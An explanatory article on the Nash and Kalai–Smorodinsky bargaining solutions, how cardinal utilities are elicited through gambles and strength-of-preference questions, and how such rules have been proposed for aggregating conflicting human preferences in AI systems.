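# Eliciting cardinal utilities from people to compute bargaining outcomes for AI

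## What does a bargaining solution need to know about each person?

A bargaining solution is a rule for choosing one outcome when several people would all gain from an agreement but disagree about which agreement is best. Economists have studied these rules since 1950, with wage disputes and trade in mind. AI researchers have adopted them because one AI system often serves people who want different things from it, such as the departments of a firm or the many users whose judgments help train a chatbot. When those wishes conflict, a bargaining solution provides a way to calculate what the system will do, based on stated principles.

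The two standard bargaining rules, the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky (KS) solution, both need *cardinal utilities* from every party. A cardinal utility assigns each outcome a number, and both the order of the numbers and the ratios of the differences between them are meaningful. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, for example, their cardinal utilities also show how close B is to A relative to C. The two rules differ in what else they need.

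### Utilities and the feasible set

Suppose Ana and Ben share an AI system that can work for only one of them at a time. Ana gets a fraction x of its working time and Ben gets the rest, 1 − x. If they don't agree, neither can use it.

We can put numbers on Ana's preferences by asking her about gambles. Suppose she finds a guaranteed quarter of the system's time exactly as good as a coin toss between all of the time and none of it. If we assign 0 to none and 1 to all, the coin toss is worth 0.5 on average, so a quarter of the time must also get 0.5. Questions with other odds give the values for other shares of the time. The result is a *von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility*, defined by the property that a gamble with chance p of A and chance 1 − p of B has utility p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B).

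*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) builds its theory on this kind of utility and lists the assumptions behind it. A person can rank any two prospects, and the ranking is transitive. For any prospect that lies between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is just as good. Equally good prospects can be swapped within a larger gamble. If these assumptions hold, a utility function exists, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary. If u represents Ana's choices, so does k·u + c for any positive k, so we could also have scored "none" as 20 and "all" as 120.

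We can plot each available outcome as a point, with Ana's utility uA on one axis and Ben's utility uB on the other. The *feasible set* contains these points and every point that lotteries over the outcomes can reach. Lotteries make the set convex because Ana and Ben could agree to toss a coin between any two outcomes, and the expected utilities of the coin toss lie on the straight line between the two points.

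The *disagreement point* (dA, dB) is the pair of utilities the parties get if they reach no agreement. The *ideal point* (mA, mB) is the pair of each party's highest utility among the outcomes that leave nobody worse off than they would be without an agreement. The ideal point normally lies outside the feasible set, since Ana and Ben cannot both have all of the system's time.

### The Nash solution

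Nash's rule picks the feasible point, with nobody below the disagreement point, at which the product of the gains is largest:

maximize (uA − dA) × (uB − dB).

Nash did not start from the product. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and proved that only this one meets them. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, gives the four conditions in compact form:

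- Efficiency: no other feasible outcome is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: if the feasible set looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same.
- Independence of linear transformations: a change of anyone's unit (or zero) does not change the chosen outcome.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if outcomes drop out of the feasible set and the chosen one remains, it stays the choice.

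The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, distinguishes Nash's rule from the KS solution. To prove that the conditions together imply Nash's rule, we can set both parties' zeros at the disagreement point and choose the units so that the feasible point with the largest product of utilities becomes (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because the line from such a point to (1, 1) would contain feasible points with a product above 1. So the feasible set fits inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line uA + uB = 2. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the solution for that square. Since the feasible set is a part of the square that contains (1, 1), independence of irrelevant alternatives makes (1, 1) its solution too.

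Roth also showed that the theorem doesn't need to assume efficiency. The same rule follows from the other conditions if both parties must end up strictly better off than they would without an agreement.

In Nash's example, Bill owns five things and Jack owns four, and they can barter. Each man assigns a value to each of the nine things. Jack's pen, for instance, is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If they make no deal, each keeps what he has. The product of their gains is largest when Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60.

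### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms for two parties and proved that they too single out one rule. It gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could have hoped for, and makes the fraction as large as possible:

(uA − dA) / (mA − dA) = (uB − dB) / (mB − dB).

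On the plot, the solution is the last feasible point on the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point.

The KS solution replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with *individual monotonicity*. Under this axiom, if the range of utilities open to the first person stays the same, but the second can now get at least as much as before at every level the first might demand, the second should not end up worse off. The Nash solution violates this. Suppose a system can work only for the first person, which gives utilities (1, 0), only for the second, which gives (0, 1), or on a joint project worth 0.75 to each. If they don't agree, both get 0. The Nash solution is the joint project. An upgrade then makes the project worth 1 to the first person and 0.7 to the second. With lotteries, the second person can now get at least as much as before at every level the first might demand,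 but the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), so her utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The KS solution goes from 0.75 for each to about 0.77 for each.

In Nash's barter example, a small correction to how much Jack values Bill's box changes the KS outcome but not the Nash outcome, although the box never changes hands in either. Based on Nash's table, Bill could gain at most 18 without leaving Jack worse off, and Jack could gain at most 8.5 without leaving Bill worse off. The KS solution is a lottery that has about an 86% chance of giving the same trade as Nash's and otherwise gives that trade except that Jack keeps his knife. Each gets about 62% of his maximum gain. Calculating Jack's maximum requires knowing how much he values the box, so the KS outcome depends on that value.

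With more than two parties, the Nash formula has more factors. The KS rule has to be modified, because the line to the ideal point can stop where somebody could still gain without anyone else losing. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) fixes this by raising the smallest fraction as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Under one of Imai's axioms, removing outcomes that weren't chosen doesn't change the solution, provided the ideal point stays the same. So even with more than two parties, the ideal point is the only extra information needed.

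### Why neither rule compares people

Suppose we rescale Ana's utilities from uA to k·uA + c. Her disagreement utility and her best utility change in the same way, so c cancels out of each gain and k multiplies it. The Nash product becomes k times as large at every point, so the same point still maximizes it. In the KS formula, k appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Neither solution therefore requires knowing whether one unit of Ana's utility amounts to as much as one unit of Ben's.

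Not having to compare utilities between people is very convenient, because no accepted method exists for doing so, but it also has a drawback. If Ana runs a clinic on the system and Ben plays games on it, and each finds every extra hour as valuable as the last, both solutions give each of them half the time. A rule that maximizes the sum of utilities could favour the clinic, but only after someone had set a common unit for Ana's and Ben's utilities.

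Only the zero and the unit of each person's utility scale can be chosen freely. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) points out that a curved rescaling can change both solutions even when it preserves the person's ranking of the outcomes, so rankings alone are not enough.

| Input | Nash | KS | In the Ana and Ben example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's cardinal utilities for the available outcomes | needed | needed | x^a and (1 − x)^b |
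| Disagreement point | needed | needed | (0, 0) |
| Ideal point | not needed | needed | (1, 1) |
| A common unit across people | not needed | not needed | none |

If we already know everyone's utilities for every feasible outcome, we can find the ideal point without measuring anything else. In practice, an interviewer asks about only a handful of outcomes, and these may not include each person's best attainable one.

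A bargaining solution ignores everything outside the table, including what the outcomes are. Two disputes with the same plot of utilities get the same answer, whether they concern working hours or water rights. de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, observes that working purely with utilities is unusual in economic theory, and restates Nash's axioms for actual goods and lotteries over them. To get a unique solution again, de Clippel has to add the condition that preferences over infeasible outcomes make no difference. Questionnaire designers can therefore leave out a great many questions, because they don't need to ask about those outcomes.

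### Ana and Ben in numbers

Let Ana's utility for a share x of the time be x^a and Ben's be (1 − x)^b, with a and b above 0 and at most 1. If they don't agree, both get a utility of 0. A person with an exponent of 1 values half the time exactly as much as a coin toss for all or none of it. Ana in the earlier coin toss has an exponent of 0.5, so she gets half of her possible utility from the first quarter of the time. Because the exponents are at most 1, neither person prefers a gamble to getting its average share for certain, so lotteries over shares add nothing useful.

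For the Nash solution, maximize x^a · (1 − x)^b. The logarithm has its maximum in the same place and is easier to handle: a·ln x + b·ln(1 − x). Setting its derivative to zero gives a/x = b/(1 − x), and so

x = a / (a + b).

For the KS solution, the most Ana can get is the whole of the time, with utility 1, and the same goes for Ben. The ideal point is (1, 1), the largest gains are equal, and the condition reduces to

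x^a = (1 − x)^b.

If a = b = 1, both rules give x = 0.5. If Ana's exponent falls to 0.5 and Ben's stays at 1, the Nash share is 0.5/1.5 = 0.333. The KS condition becomes √x = 1 − x. Squaring gives x² − 3x + 1 = 0, whose root between 0 and 1 is 0.382. At the Nash share, Ana has utility 0.577 and Ben has 0.667. At the KS share, both have 0.618.

Ana prefers more time to less in both cases, so she ranks every pair of shares the same way. Only the bend in her curve has changed, and because of it she loses a sixth of the system's time under one rule and about an eighth under the other. Whether that is fair depends on why her curve bends. Her smaller share looks reasonable if the curve bends because she needs little time to be well served. But if it bends only because she dislikes gambling, Ben has gained from a trait unrelated to how much either of them needs the system.

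The ideal point can matter just as much. If a = b = 1 again, but a licence condition caps Ana's share at 60%, an equal split is still available and the Nash solution still picks it. But Ana's largest possible gain drops to 0.6, so the KS condition becomes x/0.6 = 1 − x and her share falls to 0.375. A wrong belief about the most Ana could have gained would distort the KS outcome in the same way as a real cap.

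### Proposals to use such rules in AI

Nash avoided the problem of measuring utilities by assuming that bargainers are "highly rational", can accurately compare their own desires, and fully know each other's tastes. Most work on AI makes some version of these assumptions.

Researchers in cooperative AI, who study how separately built systems can reach mutual gains, specify the utilities as part of the set-up. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers companies that each train an agent to negotiate for them. In one of its games, two players get payoffs of 4 and 1 if both choose the first option, 2 and 2 if both choose the second, and nothing if they fail to match. Maximizing the sum favours the first option, and maximizing the lower payoff favours the second. The Nash and KS solutions both favour a fair coin toss between them,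 with expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Agents trained on different rules can therefore fail to coordinate, even though each follows a defensible principle. The first two rules also depend on the unit of utility. If the second player's payoffs are multiplied by four, the sum rule and the lower-payoff rule swap recommendations, while the Nash and KS solutions still favour the coin toss. Stastny and colleagues don't need to settle which unit is right, because they write the reward functions themselves and assume that each player fully knows the other's.

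Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's judgments of their outputs, pools everyone's judgments. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) object to this in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. Suppose half of the population values responses A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Pooled comparisons show no difference between the three, so the training may end up at either extreme. Zhong and colleagues instead record which party made each pairwise comparison and estimate separate utilities for each party. They use all parties' comparisons together to do this, assuming that everyone judges responses by the same few underlying features and differs only in how to weigh them. They then maximize the Nash product, which selects B, and also consider maximizing the sum or the lowest value. They take the list of parties as given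 and assume that nobody answers strategically.

Zhong and colleagues' version of the product has no measured disagreement point. Comparisons reveal only differences in utility, so adding a constant to all of a party's utilities leaves the data unchanged. They fix one constant for everybody, large enough to keep all values positive, and state that a different constant may lead to a different policy. In the example of Ana and Ben, with a = 0.5 and b = 1, adding 1 to both utilities before multiplying lowers Ana's share from 0.333 to 0.301, and adding 10 lowers it to 0.261. As the constant grows, her share approaches 0.25, the share that maximizes the sum of the two utilities. A Nash product with an arbitrary zero can therefore approach the result of a utilitarian sum, and bring back the comparison between people that Nash's rule was meant to avoid.

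In contractualist alignment, an AI system should act on terms the affected people would agree to under fair conditions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025) measures the ideal agreement by the Nash product of everyone's gains over a baseline without cooperation, and mentions the KS solution as another way to define it. The paper is the most explicit about where the utilities might come from: actual negotiation, simulated negotiation, or reasonable guesses about what people want. To account for uncertainty, the proposed system should choose the method with the highest expected Nash product minus a penalty for the resources it uses, including those needed to ask people.

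Under that formula, whether to ask Ana at all depends on the arbitrary unit used for her utilities. Making the unit ten times as fine multiplies the product by ten but leaves the cost of asking her unchanged. The experiment accompanying the proposal avoids this problem because it never computes the formula. Levine and colleagues prompted language models to reason about invented cases, either by applying rules or by imagining a negotiation, and scored the models' verdicts against answers the researchers had written.

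Gupta and colleagues doubt that people's utilities can always be collected. A person may know clearly what bargain they want but be unable to say what some arbitrary other outcome is worth to them, and a person who can say may prefer to keep it private.

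## Do utilities taken from gambles measure how strongly people prefer things?

Ana's utilities may not show how much she wants the system's time, even if she answers every question about gambles willingly and consistently. If her curve bends partly because she dislikes gambling, it doesn't measure her *strength of preference*, which is how much more she wants one outcome than another when no risk is involved.

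### An old dispute

In the early twentieth century, most economists stopped treating utility as an amount of satisfaction. Market choices reveal only which of two things a person prefers, so economists used utility only to rank options. Someone may say they prefer $10 to nothing more strongly than they prefer $110 to $100, but most economists considered such judgments meaningless because they rest on introspection. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, brought back cardinal utility by deriving it from choices among gambles. *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007) describes the consensus that followed, which held that these utilities are cardinal in the mathematical sense but aren't the measure of satisfaction that nineteenth-century economists had in mind.

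Quiggin (2002) notes in *Expected utility* that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves denied that the cardinal utilities had any normative significance, and that the statistician Leonard Savage warned against confusing them with utility in riskless situations. Daniel Ellsberg, William Baumol and Peter Fishburn also defended this view. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa listed the opposite view among common fallacies in their 1957 textbook on game theory. They argued that if u(A) − u(B) is larger than u(C) − u(D), we can't conclude that the person prefers moving from B to A over moving from D to C.

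The economist John Harsanyi disagreed. He proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all rank gambles by the vNM assumptions, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is, then society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Harsanyi took this as support for utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and later John Weymark objected that the sum is utilitarian only if vNM utilities measure welfare, which the theorem doesn't show.

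The philosopher John Broome gives the name "Bernoulli's hypothesis" to the assumption that would connect the two, the claim that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected goodness is at least as great. In its favour, he suggests that our idea of amounts of good is vague until we have to weigh gains against each other, as we do, for example, when choosing under uncertainty. If "twice as large a gain" partly means a gain worth taking at half the odds, then gambles help define strength of preference, which leaves less room for utilities taken from them to mismeasure it.

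### Why gambles can't settle it

Let v(x) be Ana's strength of preference for a share x of the time, and let u = f(v) be her vNM utility, where f is some increasing function. Her choices among gambles depend only on the expected value of u. For any increasing f, we can find a v that produces the same u, and therefore the same choices. Asking Ana about more gambles doesn't help us identify v, because her answers depend only on u.

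Her utility √x, for example, fits all of these cases:

| Strength of preference v(x) | Function f(v) | Part of v she gets from the first half of the time |
|---|---|---|
| √x | v | 71% |
| x | √v | 50% |
| x² | v^(1/4) | 25% |

In every row, Ana finds a guaranteed quarter of the hours as good as a coin toss for all of them. In the last row, she even values later hours more than earlier ones.

James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin proposed a way to separate the two influences in 1982. Let m(x) = −v″(x)/v′(x), which measures how quickly extra time loses value to Ana when no risk is involved. Let r(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x), the usual measure of risk aversion in economics. Differentiating u = f(v) gives

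r(x) = m(x) + [−f″(v)/f′(v)] · v′(x).

The last term is the risk aversion that remains after we allow for the falling value of extra time. Dyer and Sarin call a person *relatively risk-averse* if it is positive. (Economists also use "relative risk aversion" for a different quantity, r(x) multiplied by x.) If the last term is zero everywhere, vNM utility and strength of preference can differ only in their zero and unit. For Ana, r(x) is 1/(2x). If v = √x, then m(x) is also 1/(2x) and the last term is zero. If v = x, then m(x) is zero and all of her risk aversion is relative.

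### Measuring both in one experiment

To use this formula, researchers need to measure v without gambles. Abdellaoui and colleagues measured both curves for 47 economics students in France, using hypothetical sums of 5,000 francs (about $830) or more.

For the gambles, the experimenters first offered each student a one-third chance of 5,000 francs and otherwise 2,000. They compared this with a one-third chance of a larger sum and otherwise only 1,000, and adjusted the larger sum until the student found both gambles equally good. They then replaced the 5,000 francs with that sum and repeated the procedure until they had six steps. Each step makes up for the same loss, from 2,000 francs to 1,000, at the same odds. So all six steps must be equal in utility, even if the student misjudges the odds, because the misjudgment is the same each time.

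To measure strength of preference, they used the first step as the unit of measurement and asked questions without gambles. If a student's first step went from 5,000 to 8,000 francs, they asked which sum the student preferred to 8,000 exactly as strongly as 8,000 to 5,000. They then repeated the question up the scale.

After six steps, the students had on average reached 26,810 francs with gambles and 30,161 without. Abdellaoui and colleagues found no statistically significant difference at any step (p-values between 0.12 and 0.21). But the averages without gambles were higher at every step after the first, and individual answers varied so widely that the test could have missed a modest difference. If there was a difference, it was the opposite of the one suspected in Ana's case, because the curve bent more without gambles than with them.

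More ordinary questions about gambles gave different utilities. Abdellaoui and colleagues asked 34 of the students what guaranteed sum was as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of their highest amount and a one-third chance of 5,000 francs. The average answer was 13,329 francs. If people maximize expected utility, that sum has a utility of two-thirds on a scale from 0 for the lowest amount to 1 for the highest. In the six-step method, a utility of two-thirds corresponded to 18,023 francs. Prospect theory, a model of choice in which people weight probabilities unevenly, can explain the gap. Earlier experiments had found that people treat a two-thirds chance roughly as if it were 51%. After correcting for this, the difference between the methods was no longer significant.

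The correction can change a bargaining outcome a lot. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing a block of time and both value every hour equally, but Ana treats a two-thirds chance as 51%. She finds a certain 51% of the time as good as a two-thirds chance of all of it. An interviewer who assumes expected utility will therefore assign a utility of two-thirds to getting 51% of the time. Fitting a power curve through that point gives Ana an exponent of 0.60 instead of 1. If Ben's exponent is correctly measured as 1, the Nash solution gives Ana 38% of the time and the KS solution gives her 41%. Both would give her half if they used her strength of preference. If the interviewer makes the same mistake with Ben, the errors cancel and Ana and Ben each get half.

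The experiment supports using strength-of-preference judgments alongside gambles, at least for money and on average. Several earlier studies had found that the two kinds of utility differ, but they assumed that people maximize expected utility, and different ways of asking about gambles gave utilities that differed from each other by as much. The experiment doesn't show that the two kinds agree for any particular person, because the analyses of individual students gave no significant results and Abdellaoui and colleagues applied the same probability correction to everyone. A bargaining solution needs Ana's own utility curve, which group averages can't provide.

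### Why a cautious bargainer gets less

In the example of Ana and Ben, both solutions gave Ana less time when her exponent fell. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that this holds generally. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, restate the result as follows. Replacing one bargainer with a more risk-averse one makes the opponent better off under both solutions. The new bargainer is more risk-averse if their utility is an increasing, strictly concave function φ of the old bargainer's utility.

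To see why, we can scale Ana's utility to 0 for disagreement and 1 for her best outcome, both before and after the change. Because φ is concave, it lies above the straight line between those points, so every share in between now has a higher utility. At the old KS outcome, Ana now appears to have a larger fraction of her maximum gain than Ben has of his. The rule therefore moves time from her to Ben until the fractions are equal again.

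At the Nash solution, a little more time for Ana raises her utility by the same percentage as it lowers Ben's. Because φ is concave, φ′(t)/φ(t) is smaller than 1/t, so the same extra time now raises Ana's utility by a smaller percentage than before. Giving Ben more time therefore increases the Nash product. Rausser and Simon show that the theorem depends on how Ana feels about risks that include a breakdown or a very bad deal.

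The result can reverse if the agreement itself is risky. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) cites a 1982 paper by Roth and Uriel Rothblum, which shows that a more risk-averse opponent can then be a disadvantage. For example, suppose Ana and Ben can't share the system's time and can only draw lots for all of it. Without an agreement, Ana keeps a guaranteed quarter of the time and Ben gets nothing. If Ana's exponent is 1, her disagreement utility is 0.25, and both solutions give her a 62.5% chance of winning the draw. If her exponent is 0.5, her disagreement utility rises to 0.5 and her chance rises to 75%. Ana has to give up her guaranteed share for a gamble, so the more she dislikes gambling, the better the odds Ben has to offer her.

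### Should attitudes to risk affect the division?

When Ana and Ben agree on fixed shares, it seems unfair for Ana to get less because she dislikes gambles that neither of them will face. Volij and Winter point out that this is odd. When two risk-averse people divide a dollar, the Nash solution picks fixed shares that depend on their attitudes to risk. When two people who like risk divide a dollar, it picks a coin toss for the whole dollar, however much they like risk.

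Volij and Winter trace the problem to expected utility, which uses one curve for both the value of money and the attitude to risk. They recalculated the Nash solution with Menahem Yaari's dual theory, in which people value each extra dollar equally and any dislike of risk comes from how they weight probabilities. If both bargainers are risk-averse, the division no longer changes when one becomes more risk-averse. If both like risk, the one who comes to like it more gets a smaller share. So whether risk aversion puts a bargainer at a disadvantage depends on the theory of choice that the analyst uses to interpret people's answers.

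Ariel Rubinstein, Zvi Safra and William Thomson gave the best-known defence of the Nash solution in 1992. They accepted that the product of two vNM utilities has no clear meaning. Grant and Kajii explain in *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory* that the three therefore described bargaining by the available outcomes and each person's preferences over lotteries that include disagreement. In their version, an agreement is the Nash solution if it survives every challenge in which one person demands a different outcome and is willing to risk a breakdown to get it. A challenge fails if the other person would rather run the same risk than give in.

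Suppose Ana has an exponent of 0.5, Ben has an exponent of 1, and they are about to split the time equally when Ben demands two-thirds. A 75% chance of two-thirds is as good to him as a guaranteed half, so he will insist as long as the risk of a breakdown is below 25%. Ana would rather give in and take a third if the risk is above about 18%. At a risk of 20%, Ben insists and Ana gives in, so the equal split fails. Ana can't then win the half back, because Ben would accept any risk of a breakdown that she would.

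The same reasoning works for any utilities. If y is the Nash solution and x is another outcome, then uA(y)·uB(y) is at least as large as uA(x)·uB(x), with both people's utilities set to 0 at disagreement. Ana is willing to insist on x if the chance p of avoiding a breakdown exceeds uA(y)/uA(x). But that ratio is at least uB(x)/uB(y), so Ben then prefers a chance p of y to giving her x.

This makes sense of the Nash solution as a description of negotiation. If talks can break down, someone who fears a breakdown is in a weaker position. But other models of negotiation don't always give this result. In a model by Osborne, in which bargainers are uncertain about each other, one person's greater risk aversion can hurt the opponent. The defence is also less convincing when an AI system calculates the compromise, because Ana and Ben never run the risk meant to justify her smaller share. A designer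 who wants the system to reproduce what they would have negotiated has a reason to use vNM utilities, but if the aim is to serve both people in proportion to what they want, strength of preference seems a better input.

### Experiments in which the utilities were known

Early experiments couldn't show whether people negotiate as if only their vNM utilities matter, because the researchers had to guess the utilities. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes one from 1975, in which Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen asked ten pairs of students to divide 60 poker chips. Each chip was worth one cent to one student and two cents to the other. If utility is proportional to money, both solutions give each student 30 chips. All ten pairs instead gave 40 chips to the student with the one-cent chips and 20 to the other, so that both earned 40 cents. But according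 to the Stanford lecture slides *Nash Bargaining*, game theorists weren't persuaded by experiments that assumed the same utility function for everyone.

In 1979, Roth and Malouf solved this problem by having people bargain over lottery tickets. Each player could win one personal prize, and a player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning it. Neither player won anything if they didn't agree. If we set a player's utility at 1 for the prize and 0 for nothing, a 40% chance has a utility of 0.4 by definition, however much the player dislikes risk. The researchers therefore knew the whole feasible set without asking the players about their preferences.

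The players bargained anonymously through computer terminals. In eight pairs, each player knew only their own prizes, and in 11 pairs, each knew both players' prizes. The table shows player 1's share of the tickets minus player 2's, in percentage points. The KS predictions follow from the rules of the games.

| Prizes for players 1 and 2 | Most tickets player 2 could get | Nash prediction | KS prediction | Average when players knew only their own prize | Average when players knew both prizes |
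|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60% | 0 | 25 | −1.3 | 1.9 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 100% | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 34.6 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 0 | 25 | 2.5 | 21.6 |

Players who knew only their own prizes came close to the Nash solution in every game, while the KS solution failed to predict their agreements when player 2 had a limit. When players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about two-thirds of the tickets in the game without a limit, less than the three-quarters needed to equalize expected winnings. Neither solution can explain this shift, because the prizes don't change the vNM utilities.

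Even the apparent success of the Nash solution may have been a coincidence, since equal numbers of tickets are also an obvious compromise. In their 1982 experiment, Roth and Malouf had players divide chips, and each chip given to player 2 left two fewer for player 1. If utility is proportional to money, the Nash solution gives player 1 a lead of 37.5 chips. Players who didn't know what the other's chips were worth still chose nearly equal numbers, with average leads between 2 and 7 chips.

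In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) again had players bargain over lottery tickets, with a $20 prize for one player and a $5 prize for the other. They varied who knew both prizes and whether the players knew what the other had been told. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, report that the agreements depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes and so could ask for more tickets to make up for the smaller prize. According to the lecture slides, negotiations failed most often, 33% of the time, when only the $5 player knew both prizes and the players weren't told what the other knew.

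Roth and Schoumaker suggest that information about money changes what people expect the other side to accept. Information about an artificial currency didn't have this effect in an earlier experiment, where players who knew how many chips were in each other's prizes, but not what the chips were worth in money, still divided the lottery tickets about equally.

The shift also went against the player with more money at stake. Giving every ticket to the $20 player would have maximized the players' total expected winnings, but when the prizes were known, the agreements moved towards equal expected winnings. This could not have been predicted from a more accurate measure of how strongly each player wanted the prize alone.

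## How are utilities elicited with gambles, and how consistent are the answers?

Roth and Malouf knew their players' utilities in advance because every outcome was a chance of winning one prize. Ana and Ben are dividing a system's time, so someone has to ask them what each share is worth to them. Interviewers mostly use three kinds of question about gambles. The three produce different utility curves, although they would produce the same one if people maximized expected utility and made no mistakes. The same person may also answer differently a few months later.

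### Three ways to ask

In the *standard gamble*, also called the probability-equivalence method, the outcomes stay fixed and the person adjusts the odds. The interviewer asks Ana, "You can have a quarter of the system's time for certain, or a gamble that gives you all of it or none of it. What chance of getting all of it would make the two equally good?" If Ana answers "50%", a quarter of the time has a utility of 0.5. The interviewer then repeats the question for other shares.

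In the *certainty-equivalent method*, the gamble stays fixed and the person adjusts the sure outcome. The interviewer asks: "A coin toss gives you all of the time or none of it. What guaranteed share would be just as good?" Ana's earlier answer, a quarter, is her certainty equivalent for the coin toss. Her exponent comes from solving 0.25^a = 0.5:

a = ln 0.5 / ln 0.25 = 0.5.

More generally, if she is indifferent between a sure share x and a chance p of getting everything, then a = ln p / ln x.

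A single answer always fits some power curve, so the interviewer needs more answers to check the shape. They could ask about a coin toss between a quarter and none, then one between a quarter and all. With an exponent of 0.5, Ana should answer 6.25% and 56.25%. If she answers 45% to the last question, that point alone would give an exponent of 0.36, so no power curve fits all her answers.

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) proposed the *trade-off method* for people who misjudge the odds or don't know them. Abdellaoui and colleagues later used it for their six steps with gambles. Suppose Ana compares two plans that both depend on whether a new server arrives by Monday. The interviewer says, "Plan 1 gives you 16% of the time if the server arrives and 9% if it doesn't. Plan 2 gives you only 4% if it doesn't. How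 much would plan 2 have to give you if the server arrives for the two plans to be equally good?" Ana answers "25%". The interviewer replaces the 16% with 25% and asks again, and she answers "36%". Her answers in further rounds are 49%, 64%, 81% and 100%.

As in Abdellaoui and colleagues' experiment, each step makes up for the same loss, which here is from 9% to 4%. Let π be the weight Ana gives to the server arriving. Her first answer means that

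π · [u(25%) − u(16%)] = (1 − π) · [u(9%) − u(4%)].

Her next answer gives the same equation with u(36%) − u(25%) on the left. The right-hand side hasn't changed, so the two steps are equal in utility whatever π is. Ana's answers above are what she would give if her utility were √x and she gave the server a weight of 50%. If she gave it a weight of 42%, she would answer 29%, 46%, 66% and 91% instead, and these shares are also evenly spaced in utility on the curve √x.

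The weight does have to stay the same from question to question. In prospect theory it can depend on which of a gamble's outcomes is better, so the two reference shares (4% and 9% here) must both lie below all the other shares or both above them. This is a problem for bargaining because both solutions measure Ana's gains from the disagreement point, where she gets nothing, and her answers don't cover shares below 16%. An interviewer could add a second series that starts from nothing and uses reference shares near 100%, then join the two series where they overlap. But that would make the interview longer, and Wakker and Deneffe already list the method's extra questions and more complicated gambles as disadvantages.

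### The same people, asked in all three ways

Wakker and Deneffe asked 54 students and medical residents to choose between imaginary operations that would leave them with different numbers of years to live. They also asked 42 students and finance researchers about imaginary investments. Everyone answered the trade-off questions first, then the certainty-equivalent questions. Most of the investment group and 20 of the operations group also answered standard gambles.

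To compare the results on Ana's scale, we can fit a power curve to the average answers at the middle of each range:

| | Trade-off | Certainty equivalent | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Money | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

An exponent of 1 means that every year or every unit of money is worth the same. For years of life, the answer to the standard gamble at the trade-off midpoint should have been 50% but averaged 70%. Wakker and Deneffe found that the standard gamble differed significantly from the trade-off method in both experiments, while the certainty equivalent differed only for years of life. They concluded that utility is about as curved for years of life as for money, and that people seem more cautious about their lives because their choices about them depart further from expected utility.

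The direction of the error differed between people, which the averages don't show. Of the 41 people in the final life-years analysis, 19 had certainty equivalents below their trade-off values at all three points on the scale, but six had certainty equivalents above them at all three. A correction based on the average would make the curves of those six people less accurate.

Wakker and Deneffe left out the other 13 people. Some had missed questions or given answers that implied they preferred fewer years, and for four of them no lifespan was long enough to complete the last step. A researcher can leave such people out of an average, but a bargaining solution needs a utility curve for every party.

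### Why the methods disagree

One reason is the *certainty effect*, the extra weight people give to an outcome they are sure to get. Suppose Ana prefers a guaranteed half of the system's time to an 80% chance of 70% of it. If we divide both chances by four, she has to choose between a 25% chance of half the time and a 20% chance of 70% of it. Expected utility requires her to keep the same preference, because dividing both expected utilities by four doesn't change which is larger. But many people switch to the larger share. Maurice Allais used examples like this in 1953 to challenge expected utility. The standard gamble and the certainty-equivalent method are both exposed to this effect because they compare a gamble with a sure outcome.

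As Prelec explains in *The Probability Weighting Function*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky accounted for such switches by replacing each probability p with a decision weight w(p). In 1992, they proposed the formula

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. A 10% chance then counts as about 19%, a 50% chance as 42% and a 90% chance as 71%. People with these weights take risks for unlikely gains and avoid them for likely ones, and they do the reverse with losses. Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund, in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, observed this pattern when participants put prices on gambles with real payoffs.

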